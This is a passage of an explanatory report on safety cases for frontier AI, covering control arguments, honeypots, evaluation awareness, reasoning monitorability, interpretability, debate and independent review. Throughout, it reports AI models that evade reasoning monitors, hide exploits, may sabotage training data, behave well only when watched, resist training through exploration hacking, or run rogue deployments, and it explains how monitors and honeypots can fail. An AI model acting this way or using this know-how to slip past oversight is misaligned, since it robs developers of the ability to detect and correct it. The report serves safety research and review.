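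If a developer has little evidence that its model is aligned, the other arguments in its safety case have to be stronger. Suppose a model is clearly capable of scheming and the developer wants the chance of catastrophe to be below one in 10,000. With no evidence about alignment, the developer has to show that a scheming model would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of getting past the safeguards. If it could show that the model had at most a 10% chance of scheming, it would only have to show that the chance of a scheming model getting past the safeguards was below one in 1,000.

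Balesni and colleagues apply the arguments to a hypothetical agent that prepares training data for models that its developer supplies to partner companies. The agent could tamper with the data so that those models later misdirect payments. It does well on tests of scheming reasoning, so the developer can't claim that it is unable to scheme. When told to carry out the attack in a simulation, it succeeds about half the time, so the developer can't claim that it is unable to do harm either.

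The remaining option is control. A weaker, trusted model scores the agent's work and sends the most suspicious 0.5% to human reviewers, but a red team finds that this monitor misses subtle sabotage. The developer replaces it with a copy of the agent's own model, which is better at spotting sabotage but might cooperate with the agent.

### Whether a model is unable to scheme

In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers argued that a model was unable to scheme, based on tests of stealth (the ability to get around oversight) and situational awareness (the ability to reason about itself and its circumstances).

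*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) used this argument as one component of a larger safety case. In its example, a fictional company that makes robots to work alongside people wants an AI agent to write the robots' code. The analysis had to deal with abilities that grow while the claim is in force, and with code already in products when someone discovers a problem. The paper also found that AI developers don't currently supply customers with component safety cases to build on.

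It is hard to see how an inability argument could cover the strongest models of 2026. OpenAI found that its Astra model could evade the systems that monitor its reasoning when testers told it to, and METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol hiding exploits in its intermediate submissions. These findings don't show that either model schemes. But if a model can hide what it is doing, its developer has to argue that it wouldn't choose to, or that safeguards would limit the damage.

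### What good behaviour in tests can show

The most direct evidence of alignment comes from honeypots, which are staged situations that give a model an apparent opportunity to misbehave. For example, testers might let the model find what looks like a way to copy its own weights to an outside server. If the model never takes such opportunities, the developer can argue that it probably has no hidden goals that taking them would serve.

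Balesni and colleagues list several other explanations for a clean record on honeypot tests. The model may have recognised the test, or believed the situation was real but thought the risk of getting caught was too high. It may also misbehave only rarely, say at one good opportunity in 10,000. In that case, 1,000 honeypots would have about a 10% chance of catching it, and the developer would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. At that rate, a million real opportunities would produce about a hundred incidents.

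Evaluation awareness makes the first of these explanations more likely. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. If the model recognised tests at random, this increase would weaken the evidence only slightly. A developer who ran 1,000 honeypots and saw no misbehaviour would have 794 informative results instead of 980, and the upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour (at 95% confidence) would rise from about 0.31% to 0.38%.

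But the model probably doesn't recognise tests at random. Testers can easily stage a small temptation, such as a chance to cheat on a coding task, but a believable chance to take over a company's servers is much harder to stage. The 206 tests that the model recognised could include nearly all of those about the worst behaviour. A developer should therefore report recognition separately for each kind of test and discount the kinds that the model usually recognises. Even then, the measured rate misses any recognition that leaves no trace.

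Developers could also test directly whether a model can tell honeypots from real use. In Anthropic's *Three Sketches*, an imaginary developer trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to separate the two. If the classifier fails, the tests are probably realistic, but success is harder to interpret because the classifier may have found an accidental difference that the model doesn't use.

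Balesni and colleagues think even honeypots that a model cannot recognise would not be enough, because a model that is cautious or rarely misbehaves could still pass. They want developers to also look for signs that the model is faking good behaviour, by reading its reasoning or examining its internals.

### When the reasoning becomes harder to read

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model writes there that it will behave well until its testers leave, a monitor can catch it even though its actions look fine. Developers depend on this monitoring for much of their evidence about models' intentions. For instance, Feakins and colleagues' argument against deceptive alignment relies partly on it.

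Monitorability is how much a model's chain of thought reveals about its misbehaviour. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's September 2026 finding of a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models, which makes this kind of monitoring less reliable.

OpenAI also gave reasons to worry less. Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The findings about evasion came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The company saw no sign that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and it thinks the problem may mostly be limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

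A drop in detected violations is good news if testers can see violations in the model's actions. If testers have to read the model's reasoning to find violations, they may be missing more of them. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of deceptive answers from an old model but only 50% from a new one. If it catches nine deceptive answers per 1,000 from the old model and four from the new one, deception seems to have fallen by more than half. The true numbers are ten and eight, a fall of only a fifth. A developer that compares two models this way needs to measure how well the monitor works on each.

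The limit to simpler tasks is more useful to a safety case. If a dangerous plan takes so much reasoning that the model has to write some of it down, a monitor has a chance to catch it. The developer would have to show that each serious harm requires that much reasoning, and repeat the work for every new model.

A change in how companies build models could weaken this defence. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly so that a model can do more work before it writes anything. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning. According to Gizmodo, Pachocki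 and other OpenAI researchers had co-written a paper in 2025 that called monitoring a model's reasoning valuable but "fragile".

### Evidence from inside the model

If testers can't rely on what a model writes, they can look at what happens inside it. The first of Anthropic's three sketches explores this for an imaginary model that may be capable of sabotage and of behaving differently when tested.

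The developer uses dictionary learning to break the model's internal activity into "features", patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts. It searches for features linked to deception, secret agendas and harmful plans. While the model is in use, software monitors these features and ends the session if one of the most worrying becomes active. If this happens more than a handful of times, the developer returns to a weaker model.

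The sketch also proposes a way to handle evaluation awareness. The developer tells the model either that it is in a test or that it is talking to a real person and nobody is monitoring, then adjusts features related to truth so that the model acts as if it believed the statement. If the model does no better on dangerous tasks when it "believes" it is unobserved, it probably wasn't underperforming in the tests. If it also ignores honeypots in that condition, its good behaviour probably doesn't depend on being watched.

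The developer checks the method by building misaligned models, known as model organisms, and looking for the warning features whenever these models misbehave. It also confirms that switching those features off stops the misbehaviour. Finally, one team tries to build a model whose misalignment a second team can't detect.

Examining a model's internals could reveal things that honeypots can't, but Anthropic lists serious problems with it. A feature for harmful plans may also respond when the model writes dialogue for a villain. The dictionary of features may lack the one that matters. Adjusting a model's internals may produce such unusual activity that the model notices or behaves strangely. And model organisms, which are deliberately trained to be misaligned, may differ from a model that became misaligned by accident, so catching them would be only weak evidence that the method could catch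 such a model.

The developer also has to avoid training the model on these features, since the model might then learn to suppress the warning signs while keeping the behaviour. This limits how useful the method is, because a developer that finds a bad tendency will be tempted to train it away using the signal that revealed it.

### Evidence from training

A developer could also argue that its training gives a model no reason to become deceptive. Anthropic's third sketch makes this argument for a model that will monitor other AI systems. It assumes that after initial training on text, the model can imitate many characters, including deceptive ones. The question is then whether later training with human feedback makes the deceptive ones more common.

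The developer gives the model a scratchpad hidden from the reward system, and adjusts the model so that it initially reasons deceptively between 10% and 90% of the time. A weaker model labels the scratchpads. The developer concludes that the training doesn't encourage deception if deceptive answers earn lower rewards than honest ones, no subtype of deception does better on average than honest answers, and deception becomes rarer as training continues.

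This argument addresses a cause of deception, but it covers only one stage of training. The developer needs separate evidence that the model wasn't already consistently deceptive before that stage. The argument also assumes that whatever the model could achieve through internal deceptive reasoning, it could achieve at least as well by reasoning on the scratchpad. That assumption becomes harder to defend if designs like Astra's let models do more of their reasoning internally. Anthropic concludes that none of its three sketches fully succeeds.

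### The debate sketch

The AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* makes a more ambitious argument from training. It concerns a slightly superhuman research agent in an offline datacentre. Developers send the agent a question, let it work for about 12 hours, receive a research paper and reset the datacentre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data.

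People may be unable to tell whether such an agent's answers are right, so they can't reliably reward correct ones. In debate training, one copy of the model (the "prover") supports its answer with smaller claims, and another (the "estimator") assigns each claim a probability. They pursue one disputed claim at a time until they reach a question simple enough for a human judge, or a model that imitates one. The institute's argument has four main claims, in this order:

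1. Training has made both debaters so good that neither could gain much by changing how it plays.
2. Debaters that play this well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit.
4. With so few errors, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim depends most clearly on unsolved research. Models learn from the strategies they try, so a debater could avoid learning something by never trying it. For example, it might never use a strong objection that it didn't want people to know about. The developer needs evidence that this isn't happening, but the institute admits that nobody knows how to get robust evidence of this. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, found that models specially trained to resist this type of training could do so, although monitors could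 detect them and training on worked examples quickly restored the missing abilities.

The second claim has several gaps. A dishonest debater might win with an argument that contains a flaw neither side can find in practice. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) sets out the rules that the institute hoped would prevent this. They work fully only if small changes in the estimated probabilities don't change the final answer. If this condition fails, an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument, so the method becomes less useful but not unsafe. The human judges must also be free of systematic bias, which the institute expects to be one of the hardest parts to establish. Even then, a debater could defend some false claims persuasively, for example by using a word in two senses in different parts of an argument, which these rules wouldn't catch.

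The third claim is more straightforward, provided the developer retrains the agent often enough. The third and fourth claims together limit the argument to low-stakes settings, where the agent can't do much damage before the next round of training corrects it.

An invented example illustrates the fourth claim. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions per run and at most 0.1% of them are bad, or two on average. If sabotage takes ten bad actions and bad actions occur independently, the chance of sabotage is about one in 20,000 per run. If it takes only four, the chance is about one in seven. But a scheming agent's bad actions wouldn't be independent. If the 0.1% limit holds only on average over a hundred runs, the agent could take ten bad actions in one run, behave perfectly in the others, and stay far below the limit. The developer therefore needs a limit that holds for every run.

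Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) identify a different gap in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*. A debater often has several correct arguments to choose from, so it can pick the ones that also serve a hidden aim. In their mathematical model of an earlier type of debate, a debater can still win while slightly biasing its claims to pass on information unrelated to the question, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose an extra check for persistent bias, which reduces the problem but gives the judge more work.

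This matters because the institute's second claim limits only wrong answers. The institute notes that a paper could be true but subtly misleading, and its main protection is to reset the datacentre so that small distortions don't build up across runs. Resetting wouldn't help if the people reading the papers gradually absorbed the same distortion.

The institute doesn't consider its argument strong with current techniques, and presents it as a guide to what research is missing. The argument is more useful than a general claim that the model has good character, because researchers can work on each gap separately.

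### Deferring to other AI systems

A deference argument relies on AI advisers to judge whether a system is safe. It needs evidence that the advisers are accurate on questions people can check, and a reason to expect the same accuracy on questions people can't check. The advisers must also be independent enough that they don't share the system's faults or cooperate with it. If three copies of one model agree, they may all be making the same mistake.

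The argument risks circularity because an adviser able to judge a very capable system is probably very capable itself, and so just as hard to trust. The other proposals have the same problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic's interpretability sketch relies on a weaker model to label features, and Anthropic warns that labelling the subtlest features may require a model capable enough to undermine the process. In the debate sketch, the model that imitates human judges might deliberately misrepresent them.

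A developer can avoid this circularity by starting with a model too weak to scheme and using it to check a somewhat stronger one. This works only while the weaker model can detect the stronger one's deception, and in Balesni and colleagues' example the trusted monitor was already too weak to do so.

In *Alignment Plausibility*, Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026) want developers of chatbots that offer mental health support to show that a chatbot's stated values, training and oversight are together consistent with good outcomes for patients. They warn that when one language model judges another's answers during training, alignment may be "effectively supervising itself". Their standard is easier to meet than proof of alignment, but it would still reveal when a developer had written down good values without any independent check on whether training instilled them.

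Barrett and colleagues object to relying on AI judgements that the human decision-maker doesn't understand. They propose that decision-makers state which parts of a safety argument they don't understand and whether this matters, and that assessors test whether the decision-makers can explain and challenge the rest. A decision-maker who depended entirely on AI advisers would presumably fail these tests, which Barrett and colleagues have designed but not yet tried on anyone.

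Companies already defer to AI in narrower ways. When Anthropic found that its classifiers hadn't covered its contractors, it had a model search all the contractors' messages for signs of misuse. People can check this work by reading a random sample of the messages the model didn't flag, or by planting known examples of misuse to see whether it finds them. People have no such sample for checking an AI adviser's verdict that a new and more capable system will never betray its developers.

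## Judging how much confidence the evidence supports

A reviewer can accept every test result in a safety case and still doubt that the model is safe. The tests may be weak evidence of how the model behaves in real use, and small doubts about many claims can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Safety engineers have worked for nearly two decades on ways to judge how much confidence a case deserves, and several researchers have now tried one, Assurance 2.0, on frontier AI.

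### How Assurance 2.0 works

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced the method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They aim for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that people have searched for doubts so thoroughly that they don't expect any remaining one to change the decision. The writer first builds the argument for safety. Then the writer and others look for doubts about it, called defeaters, and try to resolve them. Finally, someone assesses the remaining doubts and decides whether to accept them.

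The writer makes as many steps as possible deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the claims below it are. This often means writing down an assumption that a looser argument would leave out. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, give an example based on the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. A developer claims that it can detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. It offers three claims in support:

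- Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
- Staff update the safety case within the next five days.
- The company takes the model offline within one day of learning that its top-level claim is false.

These periods add up to seven days only if each step begins as soon as the last one ends, so the writer has to state this assumption as a "side-claim". A reviewer can then ask what happens at weekends, or when a manager wants a second opinion.

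Defeaters come in three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, for instance that earlier attacks went unnoticed for weeks. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as incomplete records of a shutdown drill. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, even if the evidence itself is accepted. For example, staff may have shut the model down promptly in the drill, but managers might hesitate when a shutdown would be expensive.

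Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. The developer can refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept the doubt after assessing its risk. Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out that Assurance 2.0 doesn't include a method for assessing that risk. This is particularly difficult for new kinds of cyberattack, because people can't estimate the harm from attacks they haven't thought of.

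Engineers disagree about how much confidence they should gain from resolving a defeater, which is a reason to doubt the safety case. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes one view that this only restores the confidence people had before they thought of the doubt, and another that the extra work justifies some additional confidence. One method reports the number of resolved defeaters, such as eight out of ten. This is easy to calculate, but it doesn't show whether the remaining two are trivial or fatal to the safety case.

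### How much a piece of evidence adds

A reviewer may be confident in a claim mainly because it seemed likely before the test. To find out how much the test contributed, Bloomfield and Rushby compare the claim's probability before and after the result, using measures such as the difference between the two probabilities or the logarithm of their ratio.

Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that a model has no hidden aims, and the model then behaves well in a honeypot test that a model without hidden aims would pass 99% of the time. If a scheming model would usually recognise the test and pass 90% of the time, the reviewer's confidence should rise only to 81%. If a scheming model would pass just 10% of the time, it should rise to 98%. How much a pass should raise confidence therefore depends on how likely a scheming model would be to pass. A second test that the model could recognise as easily as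 the first would add almost no evidence.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and others, 2026) weighs evidence in this way. It considers whether the tests measured the right abilities, whether Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on them, and whether the results would carry over to real use. It finds moderate support for the claim that the model did not reliably show the relevant abilities in these tests, but weak support for the more important claim that it lacked those abilities in deployment.

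The reviewers gave their ratings in words rather than probabilities because probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two people who weighed the evidence found that doing so made them examine it from different angles, but they did not find the ratings directly useful. The team never assessed confidence in the whole argument because too many defeaters were unresolved.

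### What testing alone can establish

If a claim is about how often something fails, a reviewer can calculate how much a clean test record proves. A system that fails with probability p on each trial has a (1 − p)^n chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is approximately:

upper limit on p ≈ 3/n

Three hundred trials without a failure only show that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show that it is below 10^-7, the figure in Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit, a developer would need about 30 million trials without a failure. With one failure, it would need about 47 million trials.

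The trials also have to resemble what the system will meet in use. Thirty million rewordings of a thousand requests are closer to a thousand trials than to thirty million. The illustrative limit is an annual probability, so each trial is a full year of use, and testing it directly would mean observing 30 million years of normal use. To stay within that limit, a model that answers a billion requests a year could cause a catastrophe on at most one in 10^16 of them.

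The developer therefore has to break the harm into steps that are common enough to test, and combine the results. Most of the uncertainty about the overall figure comes from this process.

### Combining claims and safeguards

If a conclusion depends on five independent claims and the reviewer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all five are true is 0.95^5, or about 77%. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, the reviewer would have to be about 99% sure of each claim.

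When the claims aren't independent, the chance that all five are true lies between 75% and 95%. It is lowest if no two of them can be false together, because then all the doubts add up. It is highest if the only problem that could make any of them false would make all five false, because then the doubt counts only once.

A shared cause of failure makes safeguards that back each other up more likely to fail together. Suppose a harmful request has to get past both the model's refusals and a separate classifier, and each fails 1% of the time.

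| How the failures are related | Both fail |
|---|---|
| They are independent | 0.01% |
| A tenth of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause | About 0.11% |
| All of them have a shared cause | 1% |

Even a small overlap in failures makes the two safeguards about eleven times less reliable together than they would be if they failed independently. Both could fail because of a language that neither handles well, or because a single setting controls both, like the one that disabled blocking and logging together on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

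Testing two safeguards separately can't show whether they tend to fail in the same cases. A developer could run 300 trials of each without a failure, conclude that each fails less than 1% of the time, and multiply the two rates to conclude that both fail together less than 0.01% of the time. That calculation assumes the safeguards fail independently. Confirming the 0.01% figure directly would take about 30,000 trials of the two together, with no case in which both fail.

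### Putting numbers on the cyber case

Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in part of the cyber case. The seven-day argument has seven elements: the three claims, a side-claim about the evidence for each, and the side-claim that there are no delays. They assigned these elements illustrative probabilities from 60% to 90%. Multiplying these gives about 17% confidence that the developer can detect an attack and withdraw the model in time.

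Assurance 2.0 also has a more cautious method, which subtracts the sum of the doubts from one. Here the doubts total 1.5, so the result is negative and counts as zero. To reach 95% with either method, a reviewer would need about 99.3% confidence in every element. Barrett, Fox and colleagues thought this would be extremely difficult, since one element is a forecast that executives will actually shut down a model. The seven-day argument is also only a small part of the full case.

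Both methods can penalise careful writers. Each added claim brings some doubt, so a more thorough case may score lower than a vague one. Assessors can correct for this by hand, but another assessor may then get a different result. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say the absolute figures mean little, and recommend using them to compare versions of an argument or to find where more work would help most.

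One possible way to estimate the probabilities in a safety case is a Delphi process, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried this with fifty copies of a small OpenAI model, each told to play an expert such as an economist or policy analyst. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of human forecasters on the website Metaculus.

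The panel then judged eight published doubts about the cyber template. It put the chance that models would scheme and get around fine-tuning at 19%, and rated the other seven doubts between 62% and 73% likely to hold. Barrett, Fox and colleagues count it in the method's favour that repeated runs gave similar answers. But one model played all the "experts", so their agreement shows that the method is repeatable but not that its answers are right. The researchers expect developers to use human experts for now, possibly with help from AI.

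Practitioners are also sceptical of quantitative methods. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety or security cases, and Barrett, Fox and colleagues report that only one viewed these methods positively, while 13 viewed them negatively. Participants most often gained confidence through peer review, looking for defeaters and comparing the case with checklists. They came from the researchers' professional networks, so they may not be typical. An earlier study by Graydon and Holloway gives a stronger reason for caution. They had little success reproducing published examples of quantitative methods, and found that some methods gave implausible results.

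Barrett, Fox and colleagues still recommend that developers assess confidence systematically, because doing so improves the case even when the final number is unreliable. They also want common guidelines for these assessments, and they want outside challengers to look for defeaters. For executives, they suggest a visual summary that shows the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the level of expert agreement and the numerical estimate separately, so that a weak argument isn't hidden behind a single figure.

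One proposal is to change the top-level claim of a safety case. A developer that claims its model poses no unacceptable risk leaves the reviewer to guess how likely that is to be true. The developer could instead claim that the chance of losses above a certain amount is no more than a stated percentage. It would then have to justify that percentage, and could redesign the system if the percentage was too high.

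### Different kinds of evidence

If a reviewer can't put reliable numbers on evidence, it helps to know whether the evidence is varied. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, provide a taxonomy that could be used for this. They divide claims into assertion-based, constraint-based and capability-based ones. Their types of argument are demonstrative, comparative, causal or explanatory, risk-based and normative. They also list seven families of evidence, for which the examples and doubts below are only illustrations:

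| Family | Example | Typical doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Scores on hacking tasks | The tasks may not resemble real attacks |
| Mechanistic | Activity inside the model linked to deception | The pattern may mean something else |
| Comparative | Novices with and without the model | The trial may be too small |
| Expert-driven | Estimates of how many attackers there are | The experts may share a blind spot |
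| Formal methods | A proof about the rules of a debate | The real system may not meet its conditions |
| Operational or field data | Misuse found after release | Successful attackers may go unnoticed |
| Model-based | A simulation of risk after a jailbreak | The assumptions may be wrong |

A case that relies on several of these families is less likely to fail because of one mistake. If tests, internal measurements and field data all suggest that a model isn't deceptive, a flaw in the tests alone won't overturn the conclusion. But a reviewer shouldn't simply count the families, because they may share a source of error. If field data and test scores both depend on the same classifier to spot deception, an error in the classifier would affect both.

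The categories overlap, which Lee and colleagues say is intentional because they treat the categories as different ways of looking at a case. "Comparative", for instance, is both a type of argument and a family of evidence. This makes the taxonomy more useful as a checklist than as a score. A writer can use it to see that a case contains no field data, but not to judge how much the missing data matters.

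Lee and colleagues also explain why evidence about AI is harder to keep current than evidence about a conventional machine. Many organisations build products on models that another company maintains. If that company updates a model without telling them, they may be relying on tests of a system they no longer use.

### Testing whether the decision-maker understands

Barrett and colleagues (2026) argue that writing a good safety case may no longer be sufficient proof that its authors understand the system, because companies are under pressure to decide quickly and AI can produce documents that look coherent without adding to anyone's understanding. They propose that safety cases include separate claims and evidence about that understanding.

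The first part of the method is an "Understanding Basis", which extends an Assurance 2.0 case. The people writing the case check that the parts of the argument fit together and that evidence supports them. They identify simplifications that are false but may be accurate enough for the decision, such as assuming that an AI agent is as stealthy as a person. They also compare the case with outside sources and explain any disagreement.

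In the second part, the decision-maker writes a "Personal Understanding Statement". It covers the safety argument, the system and its setting, the decision and its consequences, and the reasons for considering this decision instead of an alternative. For each of these, the decision-maker should be able to:

- reason through it
- explain it in their own words
- predict what would follow if something changed
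- challenge it
- say how it could be revised.

A decision-maker can test their understanding of the safety case by defending it without AI assistance, or by responding to a plausible but flawed argument written by an AI. They can rely on someone else's understanding, but have to say where and justify it. They also list the gaps in their own understanding. Not knowing how a test works internally may be harmless if only its result matters, but it is a reason to wait if they don't understand an assumption that the whole case rests on.

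Four people tried the method over 12 weeks, with support from a team leader and the method's developer. They played safety experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, the fictional robot maker from the previous section. RobotCorp wanted to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5.

The team first considered allowing general use of the model throughout the company, relying on Google DeepMind's argument that it could not scheme. They couldn't resolve some defeaters in that argument, so they limited the agent to product development. They also monitored its code, made the robots more resilient to harmful code, and added ways to shut down affected systems. The new claim would last three months. If RobotCorp changed to a newer model, the agent would lose permission to merge code until the company had checked it again.

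The team had no evidence yet that these controls worked, so they also changed the decision. RobotCorp would now decide whether to invest in developing the controls and gathering evidence, rather than whether to approve deployment.

The exercise also exposed gaps in the case. The team had set a target of one in 10,000 for the top-level claim but had not explained where it came from. Four properties together were supposed to keep the system safe, but nobody had shown that they couldn't all fail in the same way. When the team compared the case with British guidance on insider threats, they found that the case left out the possibility that the agent could influence employees or give another attacker access to the company's systems.

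Barrett and colleagues conclude that the method helped improve both the system and the decision. The trial gives some support for this, but the method's developer helped run it, and no second team worked without the method for comparison. Experienced safety engineers might have found the same problems using ordinary methods. The tests for decision-makers are untried, so nobody knows whether passing them would show that a person understood the case.

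### What the customer needs from the developer

RobotCorp's first difficulty was that DeepMind's published safety argument, which it hoped to reuse, was a poor substitute for a "component safety case". Manufacturers often buy a part together with such a case, which the supplier writes and the customer builds into the case for the finished product, but frontier AI developers don't yet supply them.

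The inability argument covered use inside Google and relied on Google's own oversight, so Barrett and colleagues say it was really a control argument. A customer gets the model without the people and systems that watch it. The argument also addressed only "severe harm", which it didn't define. The external reviewers took this to mean losses above $1 billion, whereas RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. The argument also had unresolved defeaters.

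Barrett and colleagues want developers to state the conditions under which their safety claims hold, the model's known failure modes, and its capabilities in an identified configuration. Suppliers in the car, rail and industrial control industries already provide similar information. A developer can state these conditions without foreseeing every use of a general-purpose model. Customers can then see which uses the developer has considered and which ones they have to justify themselves.

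After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, Barrett and colleagues doubted that a safety case for the most capable models could rest on the claim that they are unable to cause harm. A developer could in theory show that its model was aligned in every setting, but they know of no safety case that does this. Customers therefore have to design their own controls and prove that they work, and the RobotCorp team could not finish that work in 12 weeks.

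### Whether safety cases have made other industries safer

These methods would be easier to justify if safety cases had a proven record of preventing accidents, but Buhl and colleagues found only thin evidence of this. Better evidence would be hard to collect. An industry that averaged one major accident every ten years would need about 30 accident-free years after adopting safety cases before luck became an unlikely explanation. Even then, better technology or other new rules might explain the improvement.

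The remaining evidence consists mostly of professional opinion and individual cases. Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defence system's safety case that found the system might launch a missile by accident. One of the people involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers' different mindset, since they weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe. But Diemert and colleagues note that confirmation bias among people writing safety cases has contributed to severe accidents. So a safety case can expose a hazard or help people overlook one, and nobody has measured which happens more often.

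## Having the case reviewed by people who did not write it

Who reviews a safety case partly determines whether hazards are found or stay hidden. The writers have spent months arguing that the system is safe, and their employer usually wants to release it. A reviewer who did not help write the case has less reason to agree with them.

### From the writer to the decision-maker

Buhl and colleagues propose that the developer write the case, someone else review it, and a decision-maker, such as the board or a regulator, then use it. In the AI Security Institute's version, which Buhl, Hilton and colleagues drew as a diagram, a red team reviews the case and can reject it, and the decision-maker can also send it back.

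The reviewer has to check that the claims, if true, would establish the conclusion, and that the evidence supports each claim. Buhl and colleagues also want reviewers to repeat some of the tests, and who chooses those tests affects the chance of finding errors. Suppose a case rests on 200 test results, ten of them badly wrong. A reviewer who repeats 20 tests chosen at random has about a two in three chance of including at least one of the ten, but that chance may be zero if the developer chooses the 20.

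In the institute's diagram, rejected drafts go back to the writer, so the decision-maker may see only the version that passed and never learn that the red team rejected earlier ones. The red team should send the decision-maker its past objections along with its approval.

Buhl and colleagues suggest that companies could divide the work using the Three Lines Model, a common scheme for managing risk. The first line is the people who build and run the product. The second is risk specialists who advise and challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board. For a safety case, the research and product teams would write the argument and supply the evidence, and the risk specialists would challenge it. The auditors would check that the reviewers had enough time, saw what they asked for and got answers to their objections.

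All three lines still work for the company. A regulator would be more independent, but it may have to pay unusually high salaries to attract people who know enough. Buhl and colleagues suggest setting up provisional review bodies that only give advice at first and make decisions once they have had practice.

### Why writers find what they are looking for

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, explained the danger of letting people review their own safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People with a goal tend to look for evidence that they have reached it, and to interpret ambiguous evidence as showing that they have. An engineer asked to show that an aircraft is safe will collect reasons to think so, but will look in different places if asked to show that it is unsafe. Leveson therefore wanted the analysis to try to show how a system could fail.

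In the earlier cyber example, the model solved fewer hacking tasks than apprentices did. Someone writing a safety case could report that result and stop there, but a person trying to show that the model was dangerous would ask how many tasks a data analyst could solve with its help.

The best-known failure of this kind involved the Nimrod, a British surveillance aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (Charles Haddon-Cave, 2009) concluded that leaking fuel had probably touched a very hot air duct. Engineers had a good opportunity to find this fault when they wrote a safety case for the aircraft not long before the fire. But the people involved assumed that an aircraft type that had flown for more than thirty years must be safe, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

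The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the safety case for the Ministry of Defence. According to Haddon-Cave, the company left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and did not tell the ministry how many remained. The unresolved hazards included the one that probably destroyed the aircraft. The project had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but its independence didn't help because it approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

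### Recording objections and writing a risk case

One remedy is to record objections in the safety case itself, as Assurance 2.0 does with defeaters. Reviewers benefit from knowing who raised each defeater, who decided it was resolved, and why. If BAE had entered its open hazards as defeaters, every claim that depended on them would have counted as unsupported. But writers who record only their own doubts will tend to choose doubts they can answer.

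Another remedy is to have a second team write a "risk case", which argues that the system is unacceptably dangerous. Clymer and colleagues recommend that reviewers read the risk case alongside the safety case, so that they weigh arguments from both sides, as in a trial. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a third party could write the risk case for a regulator.

Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have already considered and rejected risk cases. They add that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, and that Clymer and colleagues give few details.

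The first two points are weaker than they look because "risk case" has two meanings. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming the safety case a "risk case", still a single document, so that its writers would think about risk instead of assuming safety. Clymer and colleagues want a second document, in which other people argue against the safety case. If Haddon-Cave's version is the one the ministry rejected, its decision is poor evidence about the version Clymer and colleagues propose.

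The complaint about missing details is fair. The team writing the risk case needs as much access as the team writing the safety case, or it may lose the argument only because it lacks evidence. A team whose job is to find danger may also exaggerate it. The decision-maker needs a rule for what to do when both documents are persuasive. The burden of proof should stay with the developer, so that a weak safety case fails even if the risk case is also weak.

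METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* resembles a risk case. METR asked whether the AI agents that companies used internally had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly did. The companies gave METR access to models and private information, and approved what it could disclose.

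### Outside reviewers at OpenAI in the summer of 2026

Outsiders can supply evidence for a safety case, advise its reviewers on particular questions or review the whole case. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, did two pieces of work inside OpenAI. Both show what access outsiders could get, though neither was a review of a complete safety case.

The first concerned the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for the analysis but limited it to events between 7 and 13 July. Three people worked on it at OpenAI for six days, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had earlier objected to safety cases. The excerpt in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI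 removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted.

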